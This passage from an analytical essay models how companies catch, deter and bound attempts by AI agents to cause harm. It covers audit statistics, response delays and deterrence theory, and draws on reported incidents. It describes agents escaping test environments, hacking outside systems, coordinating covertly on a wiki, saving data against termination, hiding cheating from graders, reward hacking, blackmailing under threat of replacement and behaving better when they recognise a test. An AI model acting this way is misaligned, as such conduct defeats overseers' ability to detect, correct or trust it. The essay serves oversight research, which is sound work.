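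For leverage to work, the inspected party must keep the same record from one period to the next, know that the record matters and care about future inspections. But a company can gain from using past records even if the agent knows and cares about none of this. Suppose 40 of the year's 50 attempts happen in one project that gets 20 of the 2,000 daily episodes. With ten random audits a day across all projects, the invented company catches 0.27% of attempts. If the first catch leads it to move all ten audits to that project, it covers half the project's episodes and catches 27% of the attempts there. (In practice it should keep some audits for the other projects.)

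### Copies, replacements and harmless drift

A company may run hundreds of copies of a model at once, each of which stops when its task ends, so a bad record has no later consequences for that copy. If the record belongs to the whole model instead, catching one attempt puts all 2,000 daily episodes in the watch group, and ten audits can't cover them any better than before. Leverage saves inspections only when most parties are in the ordinary group. The company can still concentrate its audits on certain projects or types of task, but this helps it find attempts more than it deters them.

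Parallel copies make sequential tests faster. If the company's agents work around the clock, 53 episodes take less than 40 minutes. But the monitor has to check episodes as fast as the copies produce them, and the alarm has to reach every copy, including those that have just started.

Replacing models often is a bigger problem when evidence builds up slowly. If the company replaces its model every 60 working days, an agent that makes 50 attempts a year makes only about 12 before it is replaced. Even pooling the evidence from exactly those 12 attempts would give just a 9% chance of an alarm. By contrast, diffuse sandbagging in every research task could show up within days. Replacement also shortens the future that review strategies rely on. Radner (1981), in *Monitoring Cooperative Agreements in a Repeated Principal-Agent Relationship*, showed that cooperation can survive in a long relationship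 with a fixed end, but only if neither side will break the agreement for a very small gain.

The company also has to recalibrate its tests for each new model. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed rules for detecting a decline in one model's reasoning over a conversation, then applied them unchanged to two other models. One rule, a cumulative sum test, detected the decline in 6 of 18 conversations with the first of these models and 1 of 18 with the second. A simpler rule detected it in 11 and 16 of the 18, but also raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations where nothing had changed.

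Behaviour also drifts for harmless reasons. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several causes: changes in prompts, users, reference documents, tools and the models themselves. These affect many episodes at once, so averaging doesn't cancel them out. Suppose they shift a pool's average up or down with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the company keeps the thresholds from the first example, the false-alarm rate rises from 0.1% to about 1.4% for pools of 100 episodes. For pools of 10,000, it rises to 38%, because a larger pool makes the test more sensitive to any shift, including a harmless one. Raising the threshold for pools of 100 restores the old false-alarm rate but lowers the chance of detecting a pool full of attempts from 97% to 67%.

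Review strategies have the same weakness. Radner assumed that luck was independent from one period to the next, and warned that the analysis would generally fail if a chance event at the start kept affecting results. Being assigned to a badly written codebase is such an event, since it makes an honest agent fail more often for as long as it works on that code.

Comparing each project with the day's average removes changes that affect all projects equally, but it also hides an agent that spreads its attempts evenly across projects. Comparing the agent with its own past fails if it has misbehaved from the beginning. The conversation study had a similar problem with one dataset, where the decline began with the first turn and left no normal period for comparison. The best detection rate there was 6.7%, with false alarms held to 5%. It is better to compare the agent's results with those of people,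 or of an older model that the company trusts more, on a sample of the same tasks. A new tool or a difficult codebase should then affect both sets of results, although a much weaker trusted model may do poorly on tasks that the agent does easily.

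## What a catch leads to, and whether it deters

Catching an attempt lowers the risk only if the company's response makes later attempts rarer, less likely to succeed or less harmful. Closing one session and permanently withdrawing a model are both responses to a catch, but they leave the agent with very different chances of success.

### Which responses end the series

| Response | Effect on the series of attempts |
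|---|---|
| Stop the episode | Ends one episode while the others continue |
| Suspend the model | Interrupts the series until the model returns |
| Examine its past work | Doesn't stop later attempts, but may undo earlier successes |
| Retrain the model | Ends the series only if training removes the tendency |
| Withdraw the model | Ends the series if every copy and derivative stops |

Stopping the episode is the quickest response, and a company can automate it. After its models attacked real systems during tests, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks an attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Stopping the episode also suits weak evidence best. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who use its models, describes a monitor that can stop a conversation. The guide warns that a flag doesn't establish that the agent disobeyed anyone.

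A suspension helps only if something important changes before the model returns. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a case where very little changed. During tests of hacking ability in the summer of 2026, agents that were meant to work separately used a shared internal service to exchange messages and reach the internet. On 5 July OpenAI took the service offline and began closing the weaknesses it knew about. The tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day the agents had found new ways to do both, and within a week they had compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. The repairs had made one method less likely to work, but the same models were still working on the same tasks.

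Examining past work can be slow, and the first search may miss something. After Anthropic found the three hacking incidents mentioned earlier, it discovered its search had left out a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. These contained a fourth incident, seven months old. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, using a simple scan to pick out 9.2 million for its model Claude to review. It found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

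Such a search may also stop later attempts from succeeding. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model at OpenAI found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Withdrawing the first model wouldn't have prevented this unless the company had also removed that material.

Retraining leaves the company with a partly new agent, whose *s* and *c* it has to estimate again. In February 2026 Anthropic instead discarded three days of training after seeing signs that a model was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. It went back to a version from before this learning and changed the tasks. Training that penalises only the attempts a monitor catches may favour conduct the monitor misses. Anthropic says it modified its training classifier to avoid rewarding evasion, and it tries not to train on a model's written reasoning,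 because doing so could teach the model to hide its thinking.

Withdrawing a model is the most reliable way to end its series of attempts, but the company has to find every copy. OpenAI had reportedly shut down all work with the model family behind the Hugging Face incident by 23 July. It then found another, little-used version and shut it down on 29 July. It had also stopped work on models derived from the main one. These steps are expensive, and OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold at the end of August. A company therefore has a reason to choose a milder response and hope it is enough.

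### What a delay costs

Suppose the company eventually withdraws the agent, but the agent makes 500 more attempts before anybody acts. With *s* at 0.001, the chance of at least one undetected success in the gap is

1 − 0.999^500

or about 39%. The agent might also have succeeded before the first catch, so its overall chance with a delay of *D* attempts is

*s*/(*s* + *c*) + *c*/(*s* + *c*) × [1 − (1 − *s*)^*D*]

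The first term is the chance of a success before the first catch. The second is the chance that the catch comes first and a success follows during the delay. With *c* at 0.01, this gives:

| Attempts before the company acts | Chance of a success in the gap | Overall chance of a success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 17.7% |
| 500 | 39.4% | 44.9% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 66.6% |

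A delay of about 105 attempts doubles the risk. That many attempts would take about two years at the invented software company, where the agent makes 50 a year, but two and a half hours for an agent that makes 1,000 a day.

People can delay a response even when the monitoring works. On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion into Hugging Face, a security tool at OpenAI raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the right test and saw that agents were using the internal service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. Coverage, flagging, reading and at least part of recognition had therefore worked, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run, and nobody did.

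OpenAI has since set a target of notifying staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Over that hour, an agent making 1,000 attempts a day would make about 42, with a 4% chance that at least one succeeds. The company couldn't apply this rule to every alert. In the example with a million episodes a day, even the high threshold produces about 500 false alarms, and a half-hour pause for each would add up to about 250 hours a day.

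OpenAI also estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is encouraging, but it comes from replaying an incident the company already understood. The June alert came much earlier and didn't help, because the run continued.

### When one catch counts against every copy

When one copy of an AI model is caught misbehaving, the other copies may have the same fault because they share the same design. Similarly, a carmaker that finds a design fault in one car's brakes has to recall every car built to that design. A company that catches an employee stealing learns little about its other employees.

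Suppose the company thinks there is a 1% chance that its model has a persistent goal of causing harm, and that a catch like the one it has just made is 50 times as likely if the model has that goal as if it doesn't. The catch raises the chance to 34%. This new estimate applies to every copy of the model, because they all have the same weights. If innocent mistakes often look like deliberate attempts, the catch might be only five times as likely, which would raise the chance to about 5%.

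Whether other copies are likely to make the same attempt depends on what caused it. If the cause is in the weights, every copy has the same tendency, but if it was an unusual instruction or a message from another agent, most copies may never encounter it. The Hugging Face incident showed that the situation can matter a lot. Some agents that found the message board refused to take part because they recognised the activity as unethical. In later tests, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software that customers use.

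A company can check how other copies of a model would behave by running the same situation again. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. When researchers reran it from different points in the transcript, it continued the attack on most tries. The original run alone would have made the other copies seem safer than they were.

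Anthropic also tested newer models in a simulation of another incident. Claude Mythos 5, the model involved in the original incident, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so roughly 30% of the time. Catching a model misbehaving is therefore some evidence that its successors would misbehave too, at least until the company has tested them.

### Becker's model of deterrence

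So far, a catch has reduced the risk by stopping an agent that would otherwise continue. It might also discourage an agent from trying in the first place. The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit a crime if they expect to gain more from it than from obeying the law. Applied to an AI agent, with its three possible results, an attempt pays if

*s* × gain > *c* × loss + cost of trying

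The gain is the value of a success to the agent, and the loss is how bad it is for the agent to be caught. An attempt that fails unnoticed brings neither. Trying also has a downside whatever the outcome, which could be the time it takes away from the assigned task.

Suppose *s* is 0.001, *c* is 0.01, a success is worth 100 to the agent, a catch loses it 5, and trying has no other downside. The expected gain is 0.1 and the expected loss is 0.05, so the agent has an incentive to try. The company could remove that incentive by doubling *c*, doubling the loss from a catch, or halving *s*. These changes are equally effective against an agent that cares only about averages.

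Becker saw that this implied a government could save money by catching very few offenders and fining them enormously, since catching people takes police and courts, while raising a fine costs almost nothing. But he noted a common view among people with experience of the courts, that offenders respond more to the chance of punishment than to its size. In his model, this holds if offenders like risk. A 10% chance of losing 10 and a 1% chance of losing 100 have the same average loss, but someone who likes risk prefers the second.

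### Certainty and severity for people

Most evidence from real crime supports the people with court experience. In his review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, Daniel Nagin (2013) concluded that a higher chance of being caught deters crime more effectively than a harsher punishment. He found little evidence that lengthening already long sentences deters enough crime to justify the cost.

The severity of a punishment does have some effect. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2007), in *Does Three Strikes Deter?*, studied a Californian law under which a third conviction could bring 25 years to life in prison. They compared people with two qualifying convictions with people who had been tried for two such offences but had only one qualifying conviction. The law reduced arrests for serious crimes in the first group by 17% to 20%, which is a modest effect for such a large threat.

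Laboratory results suggest the opposite. Lana Friesen (2012), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, found that increasing a fine deterred violations more than an equivalent increase in the chance of having to pay it. This may be because her participants knew exactly what the fine was and how likely they were to pay it, while offenders outside a laboratory often don't know the sentence for a crime and may not think much about what will happen to them in ten years.

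Speed might matter as well. A probation programme in Hawaii punished every violation quickly with a short stay in jail. In 2009 Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman reported that people in the programme were 55% less likely to be arrested for a new crime within a year. A later trial in four other states found no such improvement overall, so the case for speed as a deterrent is weaker than it first looked. (A quick response still shortens the gap in which an AI agent can succeed, whether or not it deters.)

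None of this carries over easily to AI agents. An agent might calculate more consistently than a burglar, in which case the size of the loss could matter as much as Becker's model predicts. But the agent may not know *c*, and it may have nothing it would mind losing.

### Whether an agent has anything to lose

An agent with a goal that lasts beyond the current episode has something to lose, whatever the goal is. If the company withdraws or retrains the model, later copies can't pursue that goal. Some staged tests suggest that models can act as if this mattered to them. The Jerusalem Post describes simulations from 2025 in which Claude Opus 4 engaged in blackmail and other misconduct in up to 96% of scenarios. It was most likely to do so when it faced replacement or a conflict between its goals. In the case studies by Lynch and colleagues, models also acted on motives of their own, such as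 protecting another model.

However, an agent that cares only about finishing its task loses nothing if the company withdraws the model a week later, because the episode ends whether or not the company catches anything. The blackmail tests are also weak evidence about current models. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic traces the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, and says it has removed the behaviour from newer models.

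Even if an agent did mind being withdrawn, the threat might backfire. In the 2025 tests, the prospect of replacement was one of the triggers for the misconduct. An agent that expected to be replaced anyway would have no reason to behave well to avoid it. And if the company withdraws a model for any deliberate violation, the agent has no reason to stop at a small one.

A caught agent may also lose nothing except its later attempts. That loss can't deter it from making a first attempt, because an agent that never tries gives up those attempts anyway. As in the inspection games, a company that doesn't know what the agent would mind losing can plan as if the penalty were zero and treat any deterrence as a bonus.

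### Trying often or waiting

The prospect of losing later attempts can still affect when an agent tries. Suppose one success is enough to cause the harm and the first catch ends the series. With *s* at 0.001 and *c* at 0.01, an agent that keeps trying succeeds before the first catch 9.1% of the time. If it expects a later opportunity with a better chance than that, it should wait, because a catch now would end the series before that opportunity arrives.

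Suppose the later opportunity offers a 50% chance of success. The agent should wait if the opportunity is more than about 18% likely to arrive before the company replaces the model. Frequent replacement therefore pushes a patient agent towards trying early, when its odds are poor. This helps the overseer and partly makes up for the evidence lost with each change of model.

An agent has no reason to wait if the harm is like diffuse sandbagging, where small successes add up. In the earlier example, the agent could expect 1,000 successes before it was first caught, so each day of good behaviour would delay the damage.

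Waiting is also hard for an agent that runs as many copies. If it starts each episode afresh, it has to decide to wait every time, and its output is partly random. If it waited in 9,999 episodes out of 10,000, the invented company would still face 50 attempts a year and have about a two in five chance of catching at least one. The agent would also have to recognise the right moment. In Anthropic's incidents, models repeatedly reasoned that the real internet was a simulation, despite considerable evidence against this. An agent that makes such mistakes could easily mistake a test for a real opportunity, or miss a real one.

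Still, a company shouldn't rely on seeing many clumsy attempts before a good one. A very capable agent with a lasting goal would have the strongest reasons to wait and would probably be the best at waiting.

### The incidents disclosed in 2026

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI had published 19 incidents of its agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026. Most took place in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. The four it had just added all happened in June, and OpenAI didn't know about three of them until August or September. In one, an agent found someone else's cryptocurrency wallet during a test and made a payment with it.

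Fortune (2026) reports another case, in which a group of independent researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had used a little-visited German programming wiki as a private message board for about two months. Delays like these would be very dangerous if an agent were trying to do harm. At ten attempts a day, as in the example with a million episodes, an agent would make 700 attempts during a ten-week delay and have a 50% chance of at least one undetected success.

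Anthropic disclosed four serious incidents involving seven runs. It found the last one in August, though it had occurred in January. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) adds four kinds of less severe behaviour, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Some cases involved US government agency websites, and the company considers the real-world impact minimal.

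These lists can't show how common such behaviour is. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* relies mostly on what companies have published. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to report.

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI blames its incidents on security controls that were insufficient to catch them and on models that improved faster than it had expected. Many security experts put more weight on the weak controls and argue that basic precautions could have prevented many of the incidents. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* carries a statement on the late reporting, in which OpenAI said it had treated misalignment "largely as a research question" and had written about it in research publications.

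The company now aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, while complex ones may take longer. These deadlines will speed up disclosure once an incident has been found, but several of the longest delays occurred because nobody had found the incident yet.

In July, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because a faulty setup had connected the tests to the internet and the models seemed to believe that everything was simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been willing to risk harm to finish the task.

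### Planned campaigns or persistence

Most of the evidence points to persistence at an assigned task. Anthropic found that its models pursued nothing beyond the exercises they had been given and in some cases tried to stop. It saw no sign that they tried to evade oversight. The AI newsletter Transformer interprets the Hugging Face incident similarly, saying the models broke in because it was a good way to achieve the goal OpenAI had set them.

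The agents were looking for answers to a hacking test with 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI found that in many cases agents kept going for days after they had obtained the answer, because they wrongly believed that the test also checked how they had got it.

But some of what the agents did looked like a campaign. They divided up the work and shared what they found, and some dropped their own tasks to gain access that might help the group. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, agents on the German wiki saved information in case any of them were terminated. When the administrator began deleting pages, one agent made a backup. Agents in the Hugging Face incident also tried to hide their cheating from automated graders,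 though OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive people.

The cases suggest that agents began by trying to finish difficult tasks and became organised when they found ways to communicate. Nothing published so far shows a plan to harm the developers from the start. A well-planned campaign would be less likely to appear among these cases, though, because its agents would have tried harder to avoid discovery.

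Organisation among the agents affects the odds even without a harmful plan. The simple formulas assume that no attempt affects the next, which fits Anthropic's single-agent incidents. At OpenAI, however, the message board gave the agents a shared memory, so a discovery in one episode could raise *s* in the others.

An undetected attempt to cheat in training can also lead to many more attempts later, even if the agent remembers none of it. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, argues that when a scoring program fails to detect cheating, it rewards the cheating and makes it more likely next time. OpenAI confirmed that this had happened. In one task, an agent broke into the place where the correct answer was stored, copied it and received the reward.

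An agent that persists in this way probably isn't weighing the chance of being caught against a loss, so the threat of withdrawal won't deter it. Becker's model is still useful here because it compares a crime with what a person could earn honestly. An agent with an impossible task can't earn anything honestly. Suppose solving a task earns a reward of 1 in training, and cheating earns the same reward if it goes unnoticed, which happens half the time, and nothing otherwise. Cheating then earns 0.5 on average, and giving up earns nothing. If the agent could earn 0.6 by stopping and reporting that the task was broken, it would earn more on average by doing that than by cheating, even without any punishment.

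OpenAI is extending its use of graders that reward models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. These graders have to distinguish impossible tasks from hard ones, which is difficult. If the grader in the example couldn't do this, an agent would earn more reward by giving up on any task it had less than a 60% chance of solving.

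## What a record without detections can prove

If the invented software company audits its coding agent for a year and never finds an attempt, the agent may have made none, or it may have made hundreds in episodes that nobody audited. The company can use statistics to put an upper limit on how often the agent has been trying, but the limit is probably higher than most people would guess, and it depends on assumptions that an untrusted agent could break.

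### The rule of three

If a share *p* of episodes contain an attempt, and auditors recognise every attempt they look at, one random audit finds nothing with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* audits all find nothing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the limit, the company asks how large *p* could be before a clean record became surprising. By convention, "surprising" means a chance below 5%, so the limit is the *p* that solves

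(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × log(1 − *p*) = −3.0, to one decimal place. When *p* is small, log(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If 30,000 random audits find nothing, the company can use the *rule of three* to conclude with 95% confidence that attempts occur in fewer than one episode in 10,000. That still allows up to 100 attempts in a million episodes. If each attempt has the running example's 0.001 chance (*s*) of succeeding undetected, and catching an attempt changes nothing, there is a 9.5% chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds undetected.

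The large company from earlier, which does 500 audits a day, would need 60 days to do 30,000. If ten episodes in a million contain attempts, it would still have a 74% chance of finding none of them in that time.

Auditors may also recognise only a share *d* of the attempts they audit, which raises the limit to 3/(*n* × *d*). If *d* is one half, 30,000 audits without a detection are consistent with up to 200 attempts per million episodes.

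As clean audits accumulate, the limit on the *rate* of attempts falls, but the limit on the *number* that may already have happened stays where it was. If the company audits a fixed share *f* of its episodes, that number is

3/(*f* × *d*)

and *n* has dropped out. The invented company audits 0.5% of its episodes when it picks them at random, and its auditors recognise 60% of attempts, so a clean record allows about 1,000 attempts. That is 1,000 among the half million episodes of one year, or 1,000 among the million episodes of two. To bring the limit down to the 50 attempts a year assumed so far, the company would have to audit a tenth of its episodes, or 200 a day.

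### What the rule takes for granted

The first requirement is random sampling, because a company that audits only its monitor's alerts learns only about the kinds of attempt that the monitor flags. Episodes can also be left out of the sample because nobody knows that they belong in it. Anthropic's first search for hacking incidents missed the fourth one for this reason. The search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts, but that incident's transcripts were not among them, so a more careful review would not have found it. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff came across the missing transcripts only while assembling material to share with METR.

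The company also needs to know *d*. Anthropic's second search, of 481 million transcripts, offers a rough check, because Anthropic already knew of four serious incidents and the search found all four. However, a search that finds only 47% of serious incidents would still find all four one time in 20, and it would miss all of another four about 8% of the time. The known incidents also all came from tests built by the same outside partner, so the search may do worse on other kinds of incidents.

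Planting synthetic attempts among the audits gives a better estimate of *d*, and the rule of three applies here as well. If auditors recognise all of 30 planted attempts, the company can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 10% of attempts like those. (Whether real attempts are like those is the same problem as with a monitor's miss rate.)

Finally, the agent's behaviour has to be stable. Past audits provide little evidence about a new model, so a company that replaces its model every 60 working days has to start counting again each time. At ten random audits a day, the most the invented company could ever show is that attempts occur in fewer than one episode in 120.

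A new setting can matter as much as a new model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of its test in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five, affecting real people and organisations. The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the test, had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. Someone who had seen only clean audits of ordinary office coding could not have predicted that rate.

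Unlike with ordinary tests of an average, the company can check the record as often as it likes without raising its chance of being misled. The record misleads the company only if the first 3/*p* audits are all clean, which happens 5% of the time. That figure no longer holds if the company restarts the count after each catch, because it would eventually get 30,000 clean audits in a row from almost any agent.

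### The trouble with very low rates

Aircraft engineers encountered the limits of testing decades ago. A common target for flight-control software is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that software meets this target takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 34 years on 10,000 of them.

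In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli concluded that no statistical method avoids this problem. They found that models that extrapolate from the failures engineers have already found and repaired still needed far too much testing. Combining several separately written programs would help if the programs failed independently. But confirming independence at such low failure rates would take an impossible amount of testing, and experiments like Knight and Leveson's were evidence against independence.

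Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Someone who has watched a system run for 1,000 hours without a failure, and knows nothing else about it, should give it only about an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. Littlewood and Strigini found that adding other evidence, such as good engineering practice, raises the reliability people can demonstrate, but not to ultrahigh levels.

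A company with AI agents has a big advantage over an aircraft maker because it can run a million episodes in a day. But its failures can be harder to notice than a plane crash. A hidden weakness in billing software may look like any other code, so the company has to count audits instead of episodes.

If a company wants to keep the chance of an irreversible harm below 1% over a year of 250 million episodes, attempts to cause it must succeed in fewer than one episode in 25 billion. Showing this by auditing alone would take 75 billion clean audits, or more than 400,000 years at 500 audits a day.

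Other evidence can greatly shorten the auditing. If the company knows that only one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, it can tolerate 1,000 times as many attempts and needs only 75 million clean audits. (Establishing the one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 realistic simulated attempts without a success.) But 75 million audits would still take the staff 400 years. An AI auditor that read every episode would finish in 75 days, but the value of its audits would depend on whether it could recognise an attempt. If it never recognised a certain kind of attempt, the record would look just as clean with those attempts as without them.

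### The same record and two different conclusions

The 95% in the rule of three means that if attempts were more common than the limit, at least 95% of such series of audits would find one. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that attempts are rarer than the limit. Calculating that chance requires starting with a belief about how often the agent makes attempts and using Bayes' theorem to update it with the audit results.

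Consider two managers who both see 30,000 clean audits by auditors who never miss an attempt. The first began with no idea how often the agent makes attempts, and thought every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. This manager is now 95% sure that the rate is below one in 10,000, exactly as the rule of three suggests. But the chance that the next million episodes contain no attempt at all is, for this manager, only about

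30,000 / (30,000 + 1,000,000)

or 3%.

The second manager began 90% sure that the agent never makes attempts, and expected one in every 100,000 episodes if it does. After the same audits, this manager is 92% sure that the next million episodes will contain no attempt. The manager had nearly all of that confidence before the audits.

How far the audits move the second manager depends on how often a misbehaving agent would try. If *q* is the suspicion beforehand, the suspicion after *n* clean audits is

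*q* × (1 − *p*)^*n* / [*q* × (1 − *p*)^*n* + 1 − *q*]

Starting from a suspicion of 10%, this gives:

| How often a misbehaving agent would try | Chance of 30,000 clean audits from such an agent | Suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 episode in 1,000 | less than one in a trillion | almost zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 0.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 74% | 7.6% |
| 1 in a million | 97% | 9.7% |

Clean audits are therefore strong evidence that an agent isn't attempting attacks constantly, provided that auditors would recognise an attack. They provide almost no evidence against rare attempts, such as one in a million episodes, and a single success may be enough for the agent to send out the customer database. Confidence about rare attempts has to come from other evidence, such as how the company trained the agent or what it is able to do.

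### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

A test that records only whether the model misbehaved loses information, because a query that nearly produced a harmful answer counts the same as one that never would. Jones and colleagues recover some of this information by measuring each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the query produces the unwanted answer. If the chance is three in 1,000, asking once will almost certainly show no problem, but asking several thousand times will reveal the risk. When the unwanted answer has an exact wording, they can instead calculate its chance from the probabilities the model gives to each successive piece of text.

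The next step is to forecast the worst query in a much larger set. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests a pattern for the top of the distribution. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score,

−log(−log *p*)

and expect the score of the worst query in *n* to rise in a straight line with log *n*. In other words, every time *n* grows tenfold, −log *p* shrinks by the same factor.

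An invented example makes this easier to see. Say the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴ and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk from 4 to 3, a fall of a quarter, and it keeps falling by a quarter:

| Number of queries | Exponent | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.6% |
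| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% |

A company that asked each of 1,000 such queries once would very probably see no harmful answer. It could still forecast that one of the next 100,000 queries would produce a harmful answer about 2% of the times it was asked.

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores. Most of their forecasts of the worst query were within a factor of ten of the truth, but some were far off. The average error, calculated on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for the simpler method, which fit a bell curve to all the scores.

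The method does better in a case closer to a clean record. Jones and colleagues took tests in which no query had exceeded a chosen level of risk, and forecast how often queries would exceed it. The method's forecasts were typically off by a factor of six or seven, while the simpler method's were off by a factor of between 2,000 and 11,000.

Jones and colleagues also tested their forecasting method on multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions, like those that make a general model act as a sales or medical assistant, and asked the model the questions under these instructions. They used tests in which no instructions had led the model to prefer the misaligned answer to forecast how often some instructions would. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 11. They caution that multiple-choice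 answers may not reflect what a model does in more open-ended work.

These forecasts all assume that test queries and real queries come from the same source. Jones and colleagues studied how risk changes with the number of queries, but not with the kind of query, and they suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release. They also propose applying the method while a model is in use, when rising elicitation probabilities could show how much longer a company can run it at low risk.

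The assumption is a strong one for an untrusted agent. A long coding task is expensive to run 1,000 times, and sabotage can't be detected by searching for a keyword, as instructions for making chlorine gas can. If the agent acts only on a kind of opportunity that the tests don't include, every measured probability is zero and there is no trend to extrapolate.

### When the agent can recognise a test

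When a company audits finished work at random, it picks the episodes after the agent has completed them, so the agent can't have behaved better in the ones that auditors read. A test built in advance doesn't guarantee this, because the agent may notice that it is a test and behave better.

To see how much this matters, take an agent that would make an attempt in one episode out of 100, but behaves well whenever it recognises a test. The company runs 500 tests, finds nothing, and began with a suspicion of 10%:

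| Share of tests the agent recognises | Chance that all 500 are clean | Suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| 90% | 61% | 6.3% |
| 98% | 90% | 9.1% |
| All | 100% | 10% |

If the agent recognises 90% of tests, the company needs ten times as many to learn as much as it would if the agent recognised none. If it recognises all of them, running more tests doesn't help.

An experiment in Anthropic's August report, which thezvi describes, suggests that this worry is realistic. Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue its reward in each episode, by cheating if necessary. On a test called ImpossibleCode, the resulting model cheated significantly less when researchers presented the exercise as a check for cheating. It often wrote that it was holding back because that was the desired behavior in the evaluation. Before this training, the model cheated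 about as often either way. So the model that cheated more was also the one that adjusted to the test. thezvi argues that awareness of tests weakens them most when the model is dangerous.

In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and warned that a model's awareness that it is being evaluated might weaken the results of alignment assessments. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

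Training can spoil a test even if the agent never notices that it is being tested. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but that it's hard to tell whether training taught the models to game them. A developer that tests a model, trains away each failure and repeats the same test will eventually get a clean result. The rule of three applies only to cases that played no part in the training.

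### How Anthropic argues that the risk is low

In its August report, Anthropic has to reason largely from the absence of harm. The report covers Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a somewhat more capable internal model that the company does not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

The report divides the risk by its source: misalignment that Anthropic already knows about, unknown misalignment that would show up across a wide range of situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. For each, Anthropic considers how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and how much of that harm people would fail to prevent.

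Anthropic judges the expected harm from known misalignment to be low. It considers severe, widespread, undetected misalignment very unlikely, partly because it has found none in its experience with earlier models or its alignment assessment of the current ones. It also judges the expected harm from context-dependent misalignment to be low, but is less confident because testing could easily miss a narrow trigger. Anthropic thinks it would probably limit the harm from known or context-dependent misalignment. It considers this only "somewhat likely" for undetected widespread misalignment, and thezvi doubts even that, because it would be hard to act against misalignment that no one had noticed anywhere.

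Much of this depends on the report's first claim, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to work against oversight without leaving evidence. In tests, the models were poor at reasoning without writing it down, keeping things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and choosing when to act. If the claim is right, a misaligned model would probably have been detected by now, so a clean record is strong evidence against misalignment. But a misaligned model with strong covert capabilities could have produced the same record, and Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if the first one is wrong.

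thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now, but notes that the evidence comes from tests, where a model with strong covert abilities might choose not to show them. The argument isn't quite circular, because a model would have to be good at hiding before it could hide that it was good at it. But it will get weaker as models improve.

The record is also much thinner in some parts of the company than in others. Anthropic's monitor reads model outputs that involve extended reasoning, and covers all of those from the most common agent setups for most internal users. Elsewhere it takes samples. With the formula 3/(*f* × *d*), and a generous assumption that monitoring recognises every attempt it sees, a clean sample would allow this many attempts:

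| Internal traffic | Share sampled | Attempts that a clean sample allows |
|---|---|---|
| Other tool use with extended reasoning | 5% | about 60 |
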